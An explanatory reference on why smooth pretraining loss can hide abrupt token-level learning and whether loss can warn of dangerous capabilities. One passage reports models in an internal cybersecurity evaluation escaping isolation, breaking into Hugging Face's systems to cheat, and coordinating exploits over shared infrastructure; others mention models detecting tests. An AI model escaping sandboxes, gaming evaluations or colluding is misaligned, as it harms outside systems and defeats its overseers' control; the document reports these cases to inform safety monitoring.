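# Detecting dangerous capability jumps during training when overall loss looks smooth

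## Loss, checkpoints and dangerous capabilities

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Over weeks or months of training, its prediction error falls, usually along a smooth curve, and the model gains abilities that nobody wrote into it, such as translation, arithmetic, programming and, in recent models, finding security holes in software. Some of these abilities could help people do serious harm, so developers test for them, and much of that testing happens near the end of training or after it. Detecting a dangerous ability earlier is harder, partly because the average prediction error, which engineers watch most closely, can keep falling smoothly while a particular ability appears abruptly.

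### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more probable. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections in the model's neural network.

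The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. The loss is 2.3 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5, and zero at complete certainty. A model that assigned equal probability to 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5 nats. Halving the probability of the right token always adds 0.69 nats, whether from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

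The per-token loss is the loss on one token in its context, and the overall loss is the average per-token loss over a whole dataset. If a dataset held only the two tokens just described, with losses of 2.3 and 0.69, its overall loss would be about 1.5 nats. Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity, since perplexity is its exponential. The perplexity here is about 4.5, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among four or five tokens.

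Training loss is measured on the text the model is learning from, so it can fall partly because the model has memorised passages it sees more than once. Engineers therefore also compute a held-out loss, on text kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes held-out losses that OpenAI recently published for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed held-out dataset drawn from the company's own codebase.

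A fixed held-out set also lets engineers measure the loss on the same token, in the same sentence, throughout training. This second use matters more for detecting sudden changes. The training loss generally can't be used this way, because a model in a large training run reads most of its text only once. Engineers can take these measurements from checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that developers already save during training so that a crash doesn't lose the whole run. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics, books, papers and code. They recorded the loss on every token of a fixed validation set (another name for held-out text) at successive checkpoints. Their overall loss curve is the mean of those thousands of individual token loss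 curves.

### Why engineers watch the loss

The first use of the loss curve is to detect faults, since a run on thousands of chips can have some that do not stop the program. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an engineers' account of training a language model, lists loss spikes and a subtle bug in the code that splits the model across chips among the problems that polished research papers leave out. If the loss jumps, or settles above the level that earlier runs led engineers to expect, they know to look for a fault.

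Overall loss is regular enough to predict. As a model grows or trains on more text, its loss falls along a power law, steeply at first and then ever more slowly towards a floor. Wang and colleagues write the relation as L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E, where a is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, E is the floor, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. Developers use such fits, known as scaling laws, to decide before training how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

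The loss also serves as a rough gauge of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a common yardstick and let it inform shared safety standards. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the idea but names two weaknesses. Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company has its own datasets and its own way of splitting text into tokens. A tokenizer that splits a page into fewer, longer tokens tends to give a higher loss per token, even if the model predicts the page equally well. Perplexity also covers only pretraining.

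Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large and varied body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training covers all the changes the developer makes to the weights afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers or actions, and the training software rewards some and penalises others. The reward may be based on people's preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

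Reinforcement learning does not train a model to predict existing text, so pretraining loss does not measure the capabilities it adds, which can be substantial. According to thezvi's reading of OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining loss despite being almost three years apart, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training. If so, a team monitoring only pretraining loss would have missed most of that progress.

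### What makes a capability dangerous

Developers use "dangerous capability" for a fairly short list of abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of leading AI companies, lists helping to develop and deliver chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating sophisticated cyberattacks, and doing AI research and development autonomously. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive its overseers and undermine their control.

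*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so being good at biology or programming is not enough to put a model on this list. Whether a skill meets the definition depends on who is using the model and what they already have. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment changes little for a private person, who would still lack centrifuges, but may change more for a state with a civilian nuclear industry.

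In biology, there can be a wide gap between a model's skill and the danger it poses. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed a multistage procedure. Both results can be right, because the models could help with writing protocols while the laboratory work remained an obstacle for these novices. Newer models may help with that work too, so such trials go out of date quickly.

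To make this something they can act on, developers set capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' published policies by the evaluation group METR, defines them as the levels at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. A typical threshold, in the Frontier Model Forum's wording, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy such weapons. This threshold concerns what people could do with a model outside the company, and no single test score is equivalent to it. Evaluators have to infer from test scores whether a model has crossed the threshold, and they can wrongly conclude that it has or that it hasn't.

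### Three curves

Much confusion about sudden capabilities comes from treating three different measurements as one. Suppose a developer is worried about a model learning to break into computer systems. The first curve it could plot is the overall loss on the whole held-out set, which includes web pages, novels and code. The second is the loss on a chosen subset of tokens, which this reference calls a loss slice. Here the slice might be the tokens in held-out security reports where the author names the faulty line of code, on the theory that a model can predict those tokens well only if it can find the fault. The third is the model's success rate on a task, measured by giving it tools and counting how often it breaks into a sealed-off practice network.

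The curves are related, but none of them determines the others. The overall loss is an average, so the loss on a slice of the data can fall steeply while the average barely moves. Wang and colleagues found that this is typical for single tokens, whose losses tend to plateau, drop over a short stretch of training and then level off again. The loss on a slice can also fall without any gain on the task, if the model has only learned the usual phrasing of security reports. It can be low long before the model can correctly carry out twenty steps in a row. Success on the task can jump during reinforcement learning, or when somebody writes a better prompt, with no change in the loss on any held-out text.

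Raschka likewise notes that log-perplexity measures prediction rather than success at solving tasks, though he finds it striking how well the two correlate. Models with lower loss are generally more able, but nobody has a table that converts a loss into a list of abilities. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value on OpenAI's chart.

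An alarm for abrupt drops in loss on some tokens is useful only to the extent that those drops lead to usable capabilities, and to dangerous ones in particular. That link needs evidence in each case, because loss can drop without a usable capability emerging, and a usable capability may be harmless.

Of the three measurements, overall training loss is the easiest to obtain, because training already computes it at every step, but it is also the least direct measure of danger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated benchmarks take days. Closer testing of a model that may be near a threshold, with experts interpreting the results, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating a whole attack, with human novices working with and without the model, takes so many resources that it may not be feasible for every model. Training normally continues during testing, so if evaluators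 take two weeks over a checkpoint, their results apply to a version of the model that is two weeks old.

Early checkpoints are also hard to test. A base model halfway through pretraining may fail a benchmark because it does not respond to the prompts as questions, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that testing before fine-tuning might not be informative. Some developers are exploring ways to evaluate a nearby checkpoint and then use automatic measurements to check that later changes stay within bounds, but the Forum does not yet consider these techniques reliable.

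Loss slices lie between the two. They need only a forward pass of the checkpoint over chosen text, without a working agent, tools or human participants, so a team can compute them many times a day. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar measure, perplexity on scientific, technical or domain-specific datasets, which gives a more continuous reading and is available before ordinary benchmarks apply. The Forum also reports that some developers have begun to build dashboards that show such indicators in real time, though this was not established practice when it wrote. Most of the later evidence concerns whether the middle curve gives useful warning of the third.

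### Why the timing matters

It matters when a dangerous ability appears during training, even if the company tests the model thoroughly before release, because the model can do harm before then. Every checkpoint is a complete, working copy of the model, so an intruder who takes one from the middle of a run gets whatever abilities the model had by then and can fine-tune it further. If a dangerous ability appears in the fourth week of a twelve-week run and the first serious test comes at the end, the weights spend eight weeks under security that the company chose for a less capable model.

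Developers also use unreleased models internally, to write code or run experiments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about this. Testing carries risks too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the evaluation. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, the trouble began weeks earlier, during training, when models that had accidentally received impossible tasks used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. OpenAI noticed after an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, and within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel. The failure there was less in detection than in the company's response, which was not proportionate to what it had already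 found. But the case does show that models can cause harm outside a company before the company releases them.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) makes the general case for studying how a network's internal mechanisms form across checkpoints. It compares analyzing a finished model to an autopsy, which can establish a cause of death but comes too late to prevent it. Monitoring during training might let developers intervene while an unwanted ability is still forming. This is still more a hope than a demonstrated result, and it depends on finding signals that are early and specific enough to act on.

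Such signals matter more for some dangers than for others. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide access to the model, so developers can deal with it close to release. It calls for earlier attention to autonomous action, deception that could corrupt the tests, and anything especially useful to a sophisticated adversary who might steal the weights.

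## How averaging hides an abrupt change

The overall loss is a mean over a very large number of tokens, so it can fall smoothly even if almost none of the individual token losses do. Abrupt drops on different tokens happen at different times, and together they produce a curve that looks smooth. The mean also divides each drop by the size of the dataset, so an abrupt drop on a few tokens is hard to see even on close examination of the curve.

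### Adding up many small drops

Suppose a held-out set contains one million tokens, and the loss on each token falls by 0.8 nats over 1% of the training run and is flat before and after. Each drop lowers the mean loss by only 0.0000008 nats. If the drops are independent and equally likely to happen at any point in the run, about 10,000 tokens are mid-drop at any moment. That number varies by chance by about 100, so the slope of the overall loss varies by about 1% and the curve looks like a straight line.

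Now suppose the same million tokens belong to 100 groups of 10,000, and the loss on all the tokens in a group drops at the same time because they depend on the same skill. On average one group is dropping at a time, but sometimes none is and sometimes two or three are, so the overall loss falls in visible steps of 0.008 nats. How smooth an average looks therefore depends on how many independent events it contains, which may be far fewer than the number of tokens.

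Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. They model the loss on one token at time t as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that in this case runs downhill:

ℓ(t) = ℓ_post + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss starts on a plateau at ℓ_post + Δ and ends on a lower plateau at ℓ_post, so Δ is the size of the drop in nats. The learning time τ is when half of the drop has happened. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4/λ, where λ is the sharpness, so doubling the sharpness halves this time.

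The speed at which this token's loss falls is a bell-shaped pulse, r(t) = Δ·λ·σ(λ(t − τ))·[1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]. The pulse is close to zero except near τ, and the area under it is Δ. The overall loss falls at the average of all these speeds. If every token had a pulse of the same shape g, shifted to its own learning time, the speed of the overall loss for N tokens would be

R(t) ≈ (1/N)·Σ g(t − τᵢ) = ∫ p(τ)·g(t − τ) dτ

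Here p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, in effect a histogram of how many tokens the model learns at each stage of training. The integral convolves p with g, which blurs the histogram by the width of one pulse.

If the histogram is smooth, sharper drops don't make the result rougher. In the extreme case, where every token's loss drops instantaneously, the pulse shrinks to a spike of area Δ, and R(t) equals Δ·p(t). The overall loss at time t is then its starting value minus Δ times the share of tokens learned so far. The loss follows the usual power law if the histogram's tail is proportional to τ^(−(α+1)), with many tokens learned early and ever fewer later. The share still to be learned at time t is then proportional to t^(−α), and so is the gap between the loss and its floor.

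The slope of the overall loss can indicate roughly how many tokens a model is learning at a given moment, but not which ones. If the loss on a token in a recipe and the loss on a token in a description of a software exploit drop by the same amount and in the same shape, swapping the times at which the model learns them would leave the overall curve unchanged.

### Grammar, skills and toy tasks

Well before this formula, researchers had the idea that a smooth loss consists of abrupt events. Some of the early evidence came from a drop visible in the overall loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps with every random seed they tried.

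This one drop contained two transitions. First, some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which other words it draws on when processing a word, began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, accuracy jumped on BLiMP, a test of whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 pairs. The researchers also trained models with a penalty that kept the heads from specialising this way. After 300,000 steps, these models had an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the normal ones, which is good evidence that the grammatical ability depends on this specialisation.

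Grammar matters in nearly every sentence, which is probably why this change showed up in the overall loss. The formation of induction heads, a copying mechanism that models acquire early in training, is similarly broad in its effects. Narrower changes can be invisible in the overall loss. In the penalised runs, Chen and colleagues saw only a gradual decline in the loss on ordinary validation text, even though the model's predictions within short phrases improved abruptly, at different times for phrases of different lengths.

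*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why learning times should have a long tail. It supposes that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or hasn't. The network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and their frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th quantum useful on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Each missing quantum adds a fixed amount to the loss on the tokens that need it. After n quanta are learned, the avoidable loss is therefore proportional to the combined frequency of those still missing, which is proportional to n^(−α). If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss also falls as a power law in training steps, with exponent α/(α+1).

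One toy dataset has 500 tasks, and in each the network must work out whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even. The dataset is built so that some tasks come up far more often than others. The loss on each task stayed on a plateau and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, repeated this with 64 simpler tasks and found that the transition in the average was 22.6 times as broad as in the median task. The network generally learned frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time at which it was learned.

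Researchers still use the quanta argument to derive scaling laws, for instance in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), but it fits real language less neatly than it fits the toy tasks. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. They call these tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. More typically, the loss improved at several sizes, which would make the token polygenic, meaning that several quanta help predict it. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden steps. They also had only one run per model size, so an apparently sharp drop on a single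 token could have been noise.

### Evidence from real training runs

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real text, following tokens through training and across model sizes. They considered whether the power law could come from the training process as a whole, from individual tokens that each follow a power law, or from differences in when the loss on each token drops. Their experiments include more than 110 runs and cover training steps, amount of data and model size. For training steps, they followed the 1.5-billion-weight model through its 300 billion tokens. For data, they trained a 290-million-weight model 50 times, on 1 billion to 35 billion tokens. For model size, they trained 60 models, with about 400 million to 6 billion weights, on 10 billion tokens each. The largest model and the longest run were separate experiments, and both are small by the standards of current commercial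 models.

Only the step axis shows what a team would see during a training run. On the data and model-size axes, each point comes from a separate run, and a token's "learning time" is the amount of data or the model size at which its loss drops.

On all three axes, the average of the fitted sigmoids closely followed the measured loss. The researchers then gave every token the same average pulse, kept only the learning times, and computed the slope of the overall loss from the convolution. This slope still closely matched the measured one. In four further tests on a very small model, with different data mixtures and two tokenizers, the match had an R² between 0.955 and 0.988, where 1 would be perfect.

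Part of this agreement is built in, because the learning times were fitted to the same token curves whose average the formula reconstructs. Two other findings are therefore more informative. First, when the researchers lined up the pulses by learning time, the average pulse had almost exactly the same shape for code, mathematics, web pages and the other kinds of text, although the drops for code were somewhat larger and sharper. The second finding comes from an artificial task, arithmetic expressions of one to ten levels of difficulty, for which they could choose the mixture in advance. When all levels were equally common, the overall loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, as one would expect if the spread of difficulties determines the shape of the curve.

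Wang and colleagues also compared three runs with different random seeds, and show examples in which the same token's loss drops at a similar time and in a similar way in each run. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) had already measured this on a larger sample in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a model with 124 million weights five times, changing the seed and the order of the text, and followed one million tokens through 222 checkpoints of each run. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Learning times had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. This largely rules out noise as the explanation, because noise wouldn't produce the same drop at the same time in five runs.

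The timing of drops in loss depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text that the model was ready to learn from, validation loss fell 11% faster. In the arithmetic task, where they could look at the mechanism, this kind of reweighting made the drops come earlier but not steeper. The model learned the examples in a similar order under two different mixtures (correlation 0.87), but the order was less consistent for examples it learned late. A learning time measured in one run is therefore only a rough guide to the next, especially for late and difficult material. It is probably even less reliable if the developer has added a lot of biology or security text between runs.

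A smooth loss curve can also arise without abrupt token learning. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to interference between the many features that a network must fit into a limited number of dimensions, and finds that this part shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width. Another part shrinks because successive layers average out errors. A larger model could therefore get slightly better at very many things at once, without any of them appearing suddenly. Both explanations may be right, since Liu's concerns network size and the results plotted against training steps concern time within a run. A smooth overall loss is therefore not evidence of hidden transitions, and the evidence for them comes from the individual token curves.

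### Why a closer look at the average does not help

Suppose a model learns to recognise a certain kind of software flaw, and this helps it predict one token in 100,000 in the held-out set. The loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 7.4, for instance from 0.1 to 0.74. But the overall loss falls by only 2/100,000, or 0.00002 nats.

This change is much smaller than the sampling error of the measured mean, which is the standard deviation of the individual token losses divided by the square root of their number. With a standard deviation of 3 nats and 10 million tokens, the error is about 0.00095 nats, 47 times the change the team wants to detect. The 3 nats is an assumed round figure, but token losses do vary widely. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that losses near zero were by far the most common, while most of the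 mean came from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats.

The team can reduce the error by comparing the same tokens at two checkpoints. Hard tokens are mostly hard at both, so their difficulty cancels out, and the error depends only on the spread in the changes. If that spread is 0.3 nats, the error falls to 0.000095 nats, which is still almost five times the signal. The real error would be larger because the calculation treats tokens as independent, and tokens from the same document aren't.

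Enlarging the held-out set to 900 million tokens would reduce the error to 0.00001 nats, half the size of the signal. But the model also keeps improving at other skills. If the overall loss falls by 0.001 nats between the two checkpoints, the new skill accounts for 2% of that fall. To notice it, the team would have to predict the other 98% almost exactly.

With 10 million tokens and the smaller error, a drop of 2 nats reaches three times the error if it affects at least about one token in 7,000. Broad changes such as the acquisition of grammar easily affect that many tokens, but most specialised knowledge probably doesn't. If we put the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia into their formula, only about the first 4,000 quanta are useful on more than one token in 100,000. This is only an indication, since the formula assumes that each token depends on a single quantum,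 but it suggests that changes are normally too small to see in the average.

Averaging over only the affected tokens removes the dilution, but identifying those tokens is hard. About 100 of the 10 million tokens in the set are affected. Their mean loss falls by the full 2 nats, with a standard error of 0.3/√100, or 0.03 nats, so the drop is easy to detect.

### From a learned token to a dangerous ability

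Even if a team measured loss on the right tokens and saw it drop, the team could not conclude that a dangerous ability had appeared abruptly, or at all.

The drop is abrupt only relative to the length of the run. A drop that takes 1% of a twelve-week run lasts about 20 hours, long enough to save and test several checkpoints. However, researchers compute the learning time in retrospect, from a curve that already has both its plateaus. During the run, the team sees that the loss has begun to fall but can't yet tell whether it will fall by 0.2 nats or 2, or whether it will climb back.

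The loss on some tokens rises again during training. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. The loss fell notably on only 26% of the tokens, while it stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. Many of the losses also kept fluctuating. Chang and colleagues likewise found tokens that their models learned and later partly forgot, often at similar points in different runs. The *Rho-1* proportions would differ in a run from scratch, where the model has more left to learn, but they show how much movement a sigmoid leaves out.

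Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the dominant event from a noisy curve. They do not claim that losses really follow it, and they let the fitted curve rise as well as fall. But a sigmoid can represent only one step, so if a token's loss falls in three stages, the fit will capture the largest or blur them together. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that one token's loss can conceal several breakthroughs. This would also be consistent with the finding that most tokens in Pythia improve at more than one model size.

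The typical drop is also modest. Across the tokens that Wang and colleagues fitted, the median was 0.815 nats, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.2 before its "learning event" would give it 0.45 afterwards, so it would still be wrong more often than not if it had to produce that token itself.

When a team measures a model's loss on a security report, the model predicts each word from the correct text that a human expert wrote before it. To carry out an attack, the model has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

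Dangerous abilities usually combine many skills. Breaking into a network might require reading unfamiliar code, spotting an error in it, knowing how the system defends itself, and writing a program that works around those defences. The quantization model is of little help here because it typically treats skills as independent contributions that add up, as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out. Whether such an ability appears abruptly or gradually depends on how the skills combine. If the task always fails when one skill is missing, success appears abruptly when the model learns the last one. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption about single tokens, which they treat as learned when the model has learned the slowest regularity needed to predict them. If a missing skill only makes success less likely, the ability improves a little with each skill learned, and with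 enough skills the increase looks gradual.

Experiments with small networks show several of these patterns. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on tasks with two components. On one task they examined closely, the loss fell partway when the network learned the first component, plateaued, and then collapsed when it learned the second. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports a sharp drop in loss when its models learned to copy a fact from earlier in the prompt. Other abilities, such as ruling out wrong answers by elimination, showed no sharp transition, apparently because they build on copying.

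No comparable experiment has followed a dangerous ability and all its component skills through the training of a large model, so it is unclear which pattern to expect. If the ability appears only once the last component skill is learned, drops in loss on the earlier skills could serve as a warning, provided that the team knows what those skills are. If the ability develops gradually, the team has more time to test for it, but an alarm triggered by a sudden drop may never go off.

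## What the overall loss can and cannot warn of

A specialised skill usually affects the loss on too few tokens to show up in the overall loss, so a smooth curve is no evidence that dangerous abilities are absent. But the loss can also fall smoothly to a level that no earlier model reached. In November and December 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how much developers can infer from that level, and both published loss figures of a kind companies rarely share.

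### The case for watching the level

Pachocki's argument for loss begins with compression. Software that predicts a text well can also store it in less space, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one quarter takes two. He regards pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of text, and most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

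If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, the loss on held-out text should fall as they develop, even if nobody has written a test for them. A benchmark covers only what its designers had in mind and stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, Pachocki gave another reason, that developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, a stage that may carry its own risks.

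According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats on OpenAI's held-out data, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. 机器之心 reports losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 0.732 for an internal model from November.

These differences look small. At a loss of 0.99, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is 0.37, and at 0.76 it is 0.47. Between those two values, OpenAI's models went from an early chatbot to producing original mathematics, although post-training contributed much of that progress. A further fall of 0.03 nats could therefore matter a good deal, even though it would be hard to see on a chart of a whole training run.

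Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). He also expects current alignment audits to work less well on models at that level, and the models to recognise more often that they are in a test or in training. He therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

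The window includes 0.693 nats, the loss at which the typical probability of the right token is one half, but there is no known reason why abilities should appear at that point. A team could use the forecast to decide when to test more widely, as its model approached the window, but not to design a test for a particular danger.

### Tasks that take off below a certain loss

Du and colleagues (2024) found older evidence that some abilities appear at a particular loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they compared models' performance on various tasks with their pretraining loss. Performance on some tasks improved from the start, but on others it stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then it improved. The threshold was the same for all the tasks with delayed improvement, and the researchers checked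 the pattern on Pythia and on LLaMA, another family of openly available models.

A take-off like this can be an artefact of how answers are scored. If a model must get all five digits of a sum right, it solves 3% of sums when it gets each digit right half the time, and 59% when it gets each digit right 90% of the time. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden ability to add. Du and colleagues repeated their analysis with continuous measures, which reflect partial progress, and still found the take-offs.

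An ability can therefore appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, and a team that knows the loss threshold can still predict when it will appear. But researchers find a threshold by watching at least one model cross it, so none is known for a dangerous ability that no model yet has. A developer also can't simply take a threshold from someone else's paper, because its value depends on the held-out text and the tokenizer.

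Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, compared checkpoints from models of different sizes and found that perplexity predicted the models' behaviour better than their size or training compute did. At a given perplexity, the loss was falling most on much the same tokens in small and large models, while on the rest it stagnated or rose before falling again. Perplexity also strongly predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size. A developer could therefore look first in smaller models for the loss thresholds at which abilities appear. This would miss abilities that first appear in the largest model, at losses lower than the smaller models reach.

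Averages over many tasks are also easier to predict than single tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre et al., 2024) used 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion weights and proposed a power law that relates perplexity to the average error over a set of tasks. Single tasks are less regular, partly because a score can depend on things the loss doesn't measure. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.3. It chooses that answer if every wrong option has less than 0.3, but not if one of them has 0.4. The loss on the right answer is 1.2 nats in both cases. A safety team cares about a few particular abilities, so it can't rely on the regularity of the average.

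### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also prefers it to training compute, the measure that several laws use to define a frontier model. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, because better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given ability.

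He objects to using loss as the basis for a limit. He starts from models with almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 both report the figures. The last column of the table gives the scores that the research group Epoch AI publishes in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

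| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so the losses in the second column can only be compared between models from the same company. o1 scored about 15 points more than GPT-4o at the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Epoch AI's scores show the same pattern, and its uncertainty ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap.

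Smaller reversals occur among this year's models. According to 机器之心's figures, an internal Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher loss (0.243) and a higher score (177.4). The 1.6-point gap may be noise, but it also suggests that ranking models by loss is unreliable when their losses are close.

Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore a reasonable basis for raising an alarm, but a high loss is not enough to give the all-clear, because reinforcement learning may have added a great deal to the model's capabilities or may soon do so.

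Pretraining loss misses about half of the progress in open-weight models, according to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models and fitted their scores on the Epoch index to two variables, the loss of the base model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The two variables together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

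The share can be much larger at times, as at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Abilities kept improving in those years. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The faster growth coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with companies putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against using loss to monitor pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 differ mainly in what OpenAI did after pretraining, and the same is probably true of the three Sonnets. The table therefore doesn't show that two checkpoints from one pretraining run can have equal loss and very different abilities.

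### Reading a break in the trend

OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the published figures. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.732, the loss of OpenAI's November internal model, to the top of Pachocki's window would take about two and a half months at the new rate and almost a year and a half at the old one.

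Abilities did not speed up as much. METR estimated that loss fell roughly four to ten times faster, according to 机器之心, and found no comparable change in the Epoch index. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't always correspond to the same gain on the index, which makes it risky to use past losses to predict a model's abilities at a loss of 0.70.

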